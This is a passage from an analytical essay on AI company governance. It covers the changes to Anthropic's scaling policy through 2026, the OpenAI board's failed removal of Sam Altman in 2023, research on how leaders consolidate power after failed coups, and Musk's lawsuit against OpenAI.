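Anthropic's defenders say that an account focused on acceleration leaves out what the company has done with its position. Ngo himself praises some of its early research, especially the work of Chris Olah's team on how neural networks function internally. Defenders add that without Anthropic, another company would take its place among the leading developers, probably one less interested in the risks and less willing to support a slowdown.

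In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for adding safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's own review of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In the review, Anthropic also credits such frameworks with informing laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes these frameworks as a foundation for the new rules.

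The policy also led Anthropic to activate stronger protections in May 2025 against theft and against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. These included filters that screen both questions and answers. The company reported that the cost was reasonable.

Anthropic had expected that evidence of a model crossing a defined danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

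The evidence that a careful lab can lead by example is mixed. Rivals copied Anthropic's practice of publishing a safety framework, which required them to give up fairly little. It's much less clear that they would copy a decision to stop development.

### What became of the promised restraint

OpenAI capped its investors' profits but removed the cap in October 2025. In its 2018 charter, it also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, but in late 2026 it was still raising billions of dollars to compete with Anthropic and other companies. Musk had promised that xAI would build a different kind of AI, not a slower one, so xAI had less restraint to abandon. Safe Superintelligence offered freedom from commercial pressure, but its founders also said at its launch that they would advance its AI's abilities as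 fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

Anthropic made the most specific promise. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. "Scaling" covered any broad increase in a model's abilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that this commitment was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". It also rejected the excuse that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, writing in a footnote that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

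Anthropic added an exception before it dropped its main promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before that change, the company still said it would pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had in place. But a footnote allowed it to lower its own requirements if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

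In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general pledge. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter recommendations "unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | How it treated careless rivals |
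|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | Their conduct was no excuse |
| May 2025 | When a model in training needed stronger security than was in place | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | When it had a significant lead, or when all its close rivals had strong safeguards | No promise to delay if a careless rival was close |

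Anthropic called its reason a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

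Anthropic deserves some credit for that candour. But under the new conditions, it promises to delay when no rival is near or when every near rival is careful, but not when a careless one is close. That last case matters most to the argument for a careful builder, which assumes that careless companies are close behind. A pause in that case might well achieve little. Even so, anyone who supported Anthropic in 2023 because it would stop if it could not control the risks was relying on a promise that it withdrew before having to make a costly pause.

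In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect in July, still current in early December, keeps the company's refusal to commit unilaterally.

On 30 November 2026 the company used that freedom to postpone its latest model by six weeks so it could strengthen its protections, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors did not treat this short delay as a serious loss.

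News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson and Nolan described a delay to the model's release, as did Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to its training. Delaying the release protects the public from misuse of the model for a while, but the company can still use it internally to develop the next one. Only a delay in training would directly slow the development of more capable models.

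## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

Unlike the founders of a rival lab, OpenAI's directors had the power to replace the company's management. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four had lost their board seats.

Most of the people involved have since given their own accounts, several of them under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Journalists Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*, and Keach Hagey, in *The Optimist*, reconstructed the events from interviews with insiders. The accounts agree on most of what happened but differ on what the directors were trying to do and how solid their evidence was.

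### How a majority against Altman formed

OpenAI's board once had nine members. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts all three as Altman's allies. If he is right, the four directors who dismissed Altman would have lost five votes to four on the old board. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey describes a year-long power struggle over who should be a director, which may explain why the seats stayed empty.

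Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

Helen Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman started in part when Sutskever approached her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever recalled that the three independent directors (Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) asked him to collect evidence after he had talked to them. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo.

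### The complaints and the evidence

Some of the complaints were about things Altman had kept from the board. Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, gives further examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.

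The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it and that his ownership was a temporary arrangement for tax reasons.

Executives had their own grievances. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, complained that Greg Brockman, who reported to her, went directly to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Altman responded to Murati's criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Altman had also promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research.

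The most serious charge involved Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023, she and her colleagues published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had never said.

This mattered because removing a director took four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman had two, and Sutskever testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported Toner's departure. McCauley's vote would have been the fourth.

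Sutskever set out his case in a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent it to the independent directors by disappearing email because he feared leaks. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that he had checked very little of this. For example, Murati had told him that Altman had misreported the legal department's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, needed a safety review. Sutskever did not ask the lawyer concerned, and he did not know whether the review had taken place. The memo also repeated second-hand stories about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. Sutskever said he hadn't thought to verify them because he fully believed Murati.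 He said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

The evidence was therefore uneven. The directors knew firsthand what Altman had or hadn't told them, and McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, but much of the memo depended on a single colleague. Murati later gave similar evidence herself, in testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

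Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that there had been "misunderstandings," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### From the vote to Altman's return

The four directors voted on Thursday 16 November and told Altman by video call at about noon the next day, Californian time, with at most ten minutes' notice. The public announcement, OpenAI (2023), explained in one sentence that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors expected "a seamless transition" and said Brockman would no longer chair the board but would stay at the company.

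Brockman resigned within hours, as did Pachocki and two other researchers. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

At one meeting, Murati and her colleagues told the directors that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. At another point, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would contradict its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that these were not.

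On Saturday the board agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but the two sides missed a deadline for settling the terms. That day or the next, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner was the most supportive director. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but worried about practical obstacles, whereas journalists reported at the time that Dario Amodei had turned the board down.

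Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. When the talks failed, the board passed over Murati, who had planned to rehire Altman, and appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly declined the job.

The directors still defended the dismissal in a statement citing Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency. But late that night Altman accepted a job leading an AI research group at Microsoft, as The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* recounts. Brockman and the other researchers who had resigned joined him.

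On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Understanding AI reported that day that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. The number eventually reached 745 out of 770, or 97%. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and said he had not been worried about losing his own shares.

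The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

Altman told the court in 2026 that he had returned at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included the departure of the old board and a say over the new one, with Nadella's approval. Both accounts can be true, because by Tuesday the directors had very little bargaining power left.

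### Was it an attempt to slow AI?

Many people assumed that the board dismissed Altman because he was moving too fast. Understanding AI cited reports that the directors had grown uncomfortable with his plans to sell OpenAI's technology. Less than two weeks before the dismissal, the company held a conference to encourage other businesses to build products on its models. Three of the four directors also had a known interest in the long-term risks of AI: Sutskever through his research, and Toner and McCauley through their links to effective altruism.

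Hao's reporting, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, gives some support to this reading. Hao reports that in mid-2023 Sutskever believed AGI was imminent and spent half his time on safety. He told three directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". McCauley testified that the board's doubts about its control over the company had grown just as the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

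OpenAI's management told staff during the crisis that Altman's dismissal was not a response to the company's safety practices. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023, later reached much the same conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board's decision resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

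That summary warrants some caution. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the investigators' report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. But WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's one-sentence public explanation was accurate and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion.

The directors who voted against Altman agree with WilmerHale about the motive. Toner told the court in 2026 that they acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any single cause. She also denied that a technical advance had frightened them. She and McCauley had some reason to play down their fears about AI, because critics were portraying them as fanatics. But their account matches the memo Sutskever wrote before the dismissal, when he had no public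 criticism to answer.

Hao reports that Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing OpenAI's research and making sound decisions about safety less likely. The board's choice of successors doesn't suggest a plan to halt the company's commercial work either. Murati already ran research, product and safety, and Shear wanted to continue selling OpenAI's products.

The proposed merger with Anthropic is harder to interpret. It would have put a company founded over safety concerns in charge of OpenAI and left one fewer company competing to develop AI. But the idea came up after Altman's dismissal, when the directors urgently needed a new leader, so it is weak evidence of why they removed him.

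Candour nevertheless mattered so much because of safety. The directors could not judge whether OpenAI was releasing its models carefully unless they could believe what Altman said about the safety committee. The removal is best understood as an attempt to make a powerful executive answerable to his board. The evidence that the directors were also trying to slow AI development is weak.

The older interpretation has still persisted. Fortune (2025) still described the original concerns about Altman's leadership and communication as particularly about AI safety. Mowshowitz blames Altman's allies for spreading the story that "the safety people" had tried to destroy the company. The board's silence made that story easier to believe.

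### Why the removal failed

Almost everyone who has studied the episode criticises the board for not explaining itself. The directors gave employees one sentence of explanation, while Altman and Brockman gave their own version by phone. The directors had counted on Murati to calm the staff, but she led the revolt. According to a passage of Hagey's book quoted by manton (2025), the directors felt unable to reveal that she had supplied some of their most detailed evidence.

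The board could have explained more than it did, although protecting a source is a respectable reason for silence and lawyers often advise companies to say little about a dismissal in case the executive sues. Mowshowitz points out that the board could at least have told Murati why it had fired Altman, and apparently did not, even while asking her to replace him. The directors could also have disclosed complaints that did not depend on her. They had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, for example, and Altman had misstated what the safety committee had approved. Toner made the point about ChatGPT publicly six months later, when it could no longer affect the outcome.

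The lack of warning is easier to defend. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". His fear was reasonable if Altman was already trying to remove Toner with a false story about McCauley. The same rule that let four directors remove Altman without notice would have let Altman and three other directors remove one of them. The Wall Street Journal also reported that, about two days before the dismissal, Sutskever saw executives say in an internal chat that OpenAI needed to shed its associations with effective altruism.

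Secrecy caused two problems. Microsoft learned of the decision too late to influence it, and then offered jobs to Altman and his supporters. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. An outside lawyer could have checked the memo's claims, but each extra interview would have made Altman more likely to find out. Sutskever attributed the rush to the board being "inexperienced".

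The directors were even less careful about who would take over. Murati seemed a sensible choice because she knew the company and shared many of their criticisms. A public search would have revealed the plan, so an interim appointment from inside was probably the best they could do in secret. But they had not made sure she would stand by the decision under pressure. During the crisis Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Her testimony in 2026 shows she had serious complaints about Altman, but she could have believed he was deceptive and still preferred him to the collapse of the company.

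Two days later, the board appointed Shear, and dozens of employees announced their resignations in response. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, which made it hard to believe that the board had a plan.

Money was also a factor. The planned sale of employees' shares had not yet gone through, and Hao reports that some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth. If the directors had waited until the sale was complete, staff would have had less to lose immediately. But employees would still have owned many shares, and the directors might have lost their majority by then.

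The share sale was probably not the only reason employees signed the letter. Hao also describes their fear that OpenAI would fail to fulfil its potential. Many may have admired Altman, or seen no reason to risk their work for a decision that nobody would explain. There is no good way to separate these motives, because employees with any of them would have signed the same letter.

The majority was fragile. It needed all four votes, and Sutskever changed his mind within three days. Hao writes that he began to waver when he saw that OpenAI might fall apart, and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. He had badly misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey writes that he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever denied this in his deposition, but said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

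After Sutskever reversed his position, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a legal majority, with three of the four votes left on the board once Altman and Brockman were gone. But they had lost their only ally on the board who held a senior position in the company and whose scientific work its researchers respected. The staff revolt was partly responsible for his reversal, so the reversal cannot have been the revolt's original cause, but it left the other three directors with almost no support inside OpenAI.

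Commentators disagree about whether better preparation would have saved the board's decision. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it, and that Altman won because his opponents handled the conflict badly. Understanding AI was more pessimistic, arguing that OpenAI could not afford its researchers or its next models unless it sold products aggressively, so any board that tried to make it more cautious would have lost the company's best people.

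That argument is weaker if the directors wanted a more honest chief executive rather than a slower company. In that case, employees may have been resisting a plan the board did not have. A fuller explanation on the first day would have corrected that mistake, and it was the remedy most clearly within the directors' power. But it would not have changed Microsoft's interests or the value of the employees' shares, so it might only have prolonged the dispute.

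### What changed at OpenAI over the next year

The board that had dismissed Altman almost completely disappeared.

| Date | Directors | How many had voted to remove Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley | 4 of 6 |
| 17 November 2023, after the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley | 4 of 4 |
| After the deal of 21 November | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 1 of 3 |
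| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | 1 of 7 |

Of the three directors who joined the board with Altman in March 2024, Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer, and Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

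OpenAI's board had formally become more independent. Outsiders held three of its six seats before the crisis and six of its seven in March 2024. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman but showed no wish to use it. After the WilmerHale review, they concluded unanimously that he and Brockman were the right leaders for the company. One of them, D'Angelo, had voted to remove Altman four months earlier.

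WilmerHale's central finding was that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A reasonable board could therefore have kept him or let him go. The new directors chose to keep him, knowing that nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave when the old board fired him.

OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and created new board committees, including one on the company's mission and strategy. These measures dealt with some of the old board's complaints, especially the difficulty of getting information from inside the company. None of them gave the directors more leverage over a chief executive whose staff would leave with him.

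Several people who had supplied evidence or votes against Altman left OpenAI. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and later said he had a new vision that was better suited to a new company. Murati left that September, while OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI's safety teams shrank as well. Hetzner reported in May 2024 that the company had disbanded its Superalignment team, which was responsible for controlling highly capable AI, after the team's leaders left. At the end of the year OpenAI dissolved Campbell's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and the danger of a few companies controlling it. The company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell could not find one that let her continue the same work, and left.

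The failed removal may have contributed to these losses because the directors most likely to object left the board. But Campbell said OpenAI had been turning from research towards commercial products throughout her years there, and the pressure to do so would have existed without the crisis. The sequence of events alone can't show how many safety staff would have stayed if the board had never acted.

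### What the old board achieved

The old board gained something from the settlement. Altman spent more than three months without a seat on the board, and Brockman did not regain his in March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on, which preserved a link with the directors who had questioned Altman. The investigation also cleared the old board of acting in bad faith, Taylor told reporters, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

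The dismissal also brought Altman's conduct into the open. Without it, Toner would have had little reason to speak publicly about the board's experience, and lawyers would have had little reason to question Sutskever about his memo. Outsiders can now compare Altman's denials with sworn testimony from two former directors and two former executives. That testimony was not available in 2023, when his employees had to choose sides. Toner and McCauley also pressed the new board. In a joint statement quoted by Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

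By May 2024, former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley no longer believed that a board could restrain an AI company. They argued in The Economist that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One badly prepared dismissal is weak evidence for such a general rule. But OpenAI's directors had about as much legal independence from investors as a company can give, and they still could not keep Altman out of office for a week.

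## Why a failed removal can strengthen a leader

When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, he had lost his board seat and faced an investigation. Within four months he had regained the seat, and only one of the other board members had ever voted against him. Political scientists have found a similar pattern among dictators who survive coups. Consolidation, a leader's gain in control after surviving an attempt at removal, usually happens in four steps.

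1. The attempt reveals who the opponents are. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year without Altman finding out, but the vote made his position public.
2. The opponents leave, or the leader's side replaces them. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Sutskever and Murati had both left the company by the following autumn.
3. The leader's supporters commit themselves in public. Anyone who signed the OpenAI staff letter would find it awkward to join a second attempt.
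4. The winners rewrite the rules so that a second attempt is harder.

On paper, OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman more easily after the failed attempt than before it. Dismissing him had taken all four of the available votes in November 2023, but from March 2024 any four of the six outside directors would have been enough. However, any director who considered a second attempt now had to expect the staff to threaten to leave again.

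It is harder to say how much more power Altman gained than he would have had without the attempt to remove him. Three board seats had been empty for months before the dismissal, and by Hagey's account he was already trying to get Toner off the board. He might well have obtained a friendlier board anyway through ordinary appointments. The failed removal gave him one quickly, though he also faced an investigation and went a few months without a board vote. It probably set back the directors' aim of making him answerable to his board, but by less than a comparison of the board before and after would suggest.

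### How a few signatures can decide the outcome

The staff letter did more than anything else to bring Altman back, but its 97% support may not mean that nearly all the staff were loyal to him. A model from sociology shows why. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also applies the model to strikes, since it is risky to be one of only a few strikers.

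Suppose that 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a letter. Five will sign regardless of what anyone else does. Another 15 will sign once they see five signatures, 30 more once they see 20, and the remaining 50 once they see 50. Now suppose that one of the first five gets nervous and decides to wait for five other signatures.

| Round | Signatures if five people start | Signatures if four people start |
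|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 |

One employee's hesitation determines whether all 100 sign the letter or embarrassingly few do, even though the other 99 have the same opinions in both cases.

More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have signed by round t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the signing stops when F(r) = r. In the example with five starters, F(0) is 5%, F(5%) is 20%, F(20%) is 50% and F(50%) is 100%, so everyone signs. With four starters, F(0) and F(4%) are both 4%, so the signing stops at 4%.

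Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The 745 signatures at OpenAI could have come from a staff of devoted Altman supporters, or from a few hundred supporters and several hundred people who doubted him but did not want to be left behind in a collapsing company. Sutskever and Murati both signed, even though both had supplied the case against him.

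The model may also explain what lowered people's thresholds. Granovetter expects tenured teachers to join a strike sooner than untenured ones, because they have less to lose. Microsoft's job offers would have had a similar effect at OpenAI by making it much safer to threaten to resign, and the board's one-sentence explanation gave employees no reason to hold out.

However, nobody measured the thresholds of OpenAI's employees, and a single early signer is decisive only if the signing would have stalled without that person. The executive team was in revolt, and Brockman and three researchers had already left, so the letter probably had far more early signers than it needed. Persuading one or two of them to wait would not have saved the board, though persuading the executives might have.

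A letter like this can also give a leader more security than its signatories intended. The next board sees 745 names but not the doubts of the people who signed, so it may overestimate how many would leave with the leader.

### Evidence from failed coups

The best data on leaders who survive attempts to remove them come from dictatorships. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin examined 139 failed coups, using records from 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They scored "personalism", or how far a dictator personally controls the regime, from 0 to 1 using eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, such as whether the dictator promotes officers for loyalty, and four concern the ruling party and senior appointments.

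On average, a dictator's score rose by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the dictator survived one, more than six times as much. In the researchers' statistical model, the typical score rises from 0.366 around the time of the failed coup to 0.497 two years later, an increase of about 36%.

The typical score fell slightly in the three years before a failed coup, which suggests that the coups were not provoked by dictators who were already seizing power. The researchers also compared 23 periods of rule that included a failed coup with a weighted mix of others whose scores had followed a similar path beforehand. They drew the comparison group from dictators who had faced a successful coup but no failed one, reasoning that luck often decides which coups succeed. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher than those of the comparison group.

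Houari Boumédiène tightened his control of Algeria after a coup against him failed. He had taken power in 1965 at the head of a 26-member council, but by 1967 his rivals outnumbered his supporters on it. He stopped convening the council and then dismissed or reassigned five of its members. The army commander Tahar Zbiri responded with a coup in December 1967, which loyal forces defeated. Within days Boumédiène controlled all senior appointments. He abolished the army's general staff, the one body through which officers could have acted together, and by 1970 the council had only 14 members.

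Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a coup, even a failed one, temporarily leaves the elite less able to organise against the ruler, who can use that time to take more power. Her data cover military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003.

Purges also seem to help a survivor stay in office. In *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, Easton and Siverson (2018) found that authoritarian leaders who purged more severely after a failed coup ruled longer. Higher military spending was not linked to longer rule. Harsh purges may partly reflect a leader's existing strength, since a weak ruler cannot risk them, so this association does not prove that purging keeps leaders in power. Other research on autocracies has linked purges to a higher risk of coups.

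The evidence that consolidation lasts is weaker. When Timoneda and his colleagues looked at whole periods of rule rather than just the three years on either side of the coup, the effect shrank and was at best marginally significant. The political scientists Thyne and Powell had earlier reported that failed coups can push rulers towards democracy, because sharing power removes the grievance behind the attempt. Later work on African cases suggested that some of that effect was a false positive.

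### Where the comparison with a company breaks down

The strongest finding in the research on failed coups concerns a kind of power Altman could not have gained, because a chief executive has no army. Personalism increased after failed coups mainly in the security forces. Control over the ruling party and senior appointments, the closest equivalent to control over a company's board and management, rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

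People who fail to remove a chief executive also have better options than failed coup plotters. Zbiri went into hiding and then fled to Tunisia, whereas Sutskever started a competing company. A chief executive who drives out critics may lose skilled people to a rival. A different group of staff could also one day use against Altman the same threat of mass departure that saved him.

Unlike coup plotters, OpenAI's directors used a power that the company's rules gave them, as WilmerHale confirmed. Their action was more like a parliament voting out a prime minister. Easton and Siverson found that democratic leaders who survived a coup gained no advantage from purges afterward, perhaps because courts, elections and a free press limit what a survivor can do. Investors, regulators and the courts place some comparable limits on a company's leader.

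One result applies fairly well to companies. Timoneda and his colleagues ran the same analysis on failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, and found no strong short-term increase in personalism after either, so danger alone was evidently not enough to produce one. They argue that a coup is different because it comes from inside the regime, so its failure exposes disloyal insiders and discourages the rest. If that is right, a failed attack from outside a company should strengthen its leader much less than a failed revolt by its own directors.

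### Musk's attempt to remove Altman in court

Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, provided a test of that prediction. He sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), a court filing made three weeks before the trial, Musk listed what he would ask for if he won:

- a permanent order holding OpenAI to safety-first development, open research and broad public benefit, with the court able to punish breaches
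- the removal of Altman from the charity's board, and of both Altman and Brockman from their jobs at the commercial company
- the transfer to the charity of the shares and other benefits the two men had gained from the business
- the return to the charity of other improper gains, including Microsoft's
- the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

Musk promised to take none of the money he demanded. The amount was up to $134 billion according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), and $150 billion according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

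The demands would have reduced Altman's power much more than the board's vote did, but their effect on the pace of AI is less clear. Court supervision of releases and fundraising could have slowed OpenAI considerably. But an order to publish its research would have helped every competitor, including Musk's xAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused Musk of trying to hamper OpenAI to benefit xAI.

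The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, and he had sued five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed as a result.

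The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. According to The Decoder, the verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about timing. The verdict therefore did not clear Altman of the accusation, although he no longer had to fear losing his job over it in that court.

Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the verdict would set a precedent for looting charities. His chances look poor, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers had said there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The defeat still stood in late November.

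### Did the lawsuit strengthen Altman?

The strongest reason to think so is OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. Few investors would want to buy shares in a company that a judge might order to become a charity again. Goldman and Semafor wrote that the verdict opened the way for OpenAI to go public.

But Musk's lawsuit had created much of the obstacle that the verdict removed. Winning put OpenAI roughly back where it would have been without the suit, minus its legal costs and two years of its executives' attention. The company gained more than that only if the verdict also discouraged other potential plaintiffs, and a ruling about Musk's delay in suing settles little about anyone else's claims.

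The later figures are inconclusive. AP reported OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion at the time of the verdict, and investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November. But its value had been rising steeply for years, and it was still raising money from private investors in November. Anthropic, which had no such lawsuit to resolve, went public first.

Little of the usual consolidation followed either. Musk was already a known opponent, and he had no allies on OpenAI's board for Altman to replace. The former directors and executives who testified about Altman's conduct had left long before. OpenAI had also finished rewriting its legal structure seven months before the verdict, so it did not use the victory to make that change.

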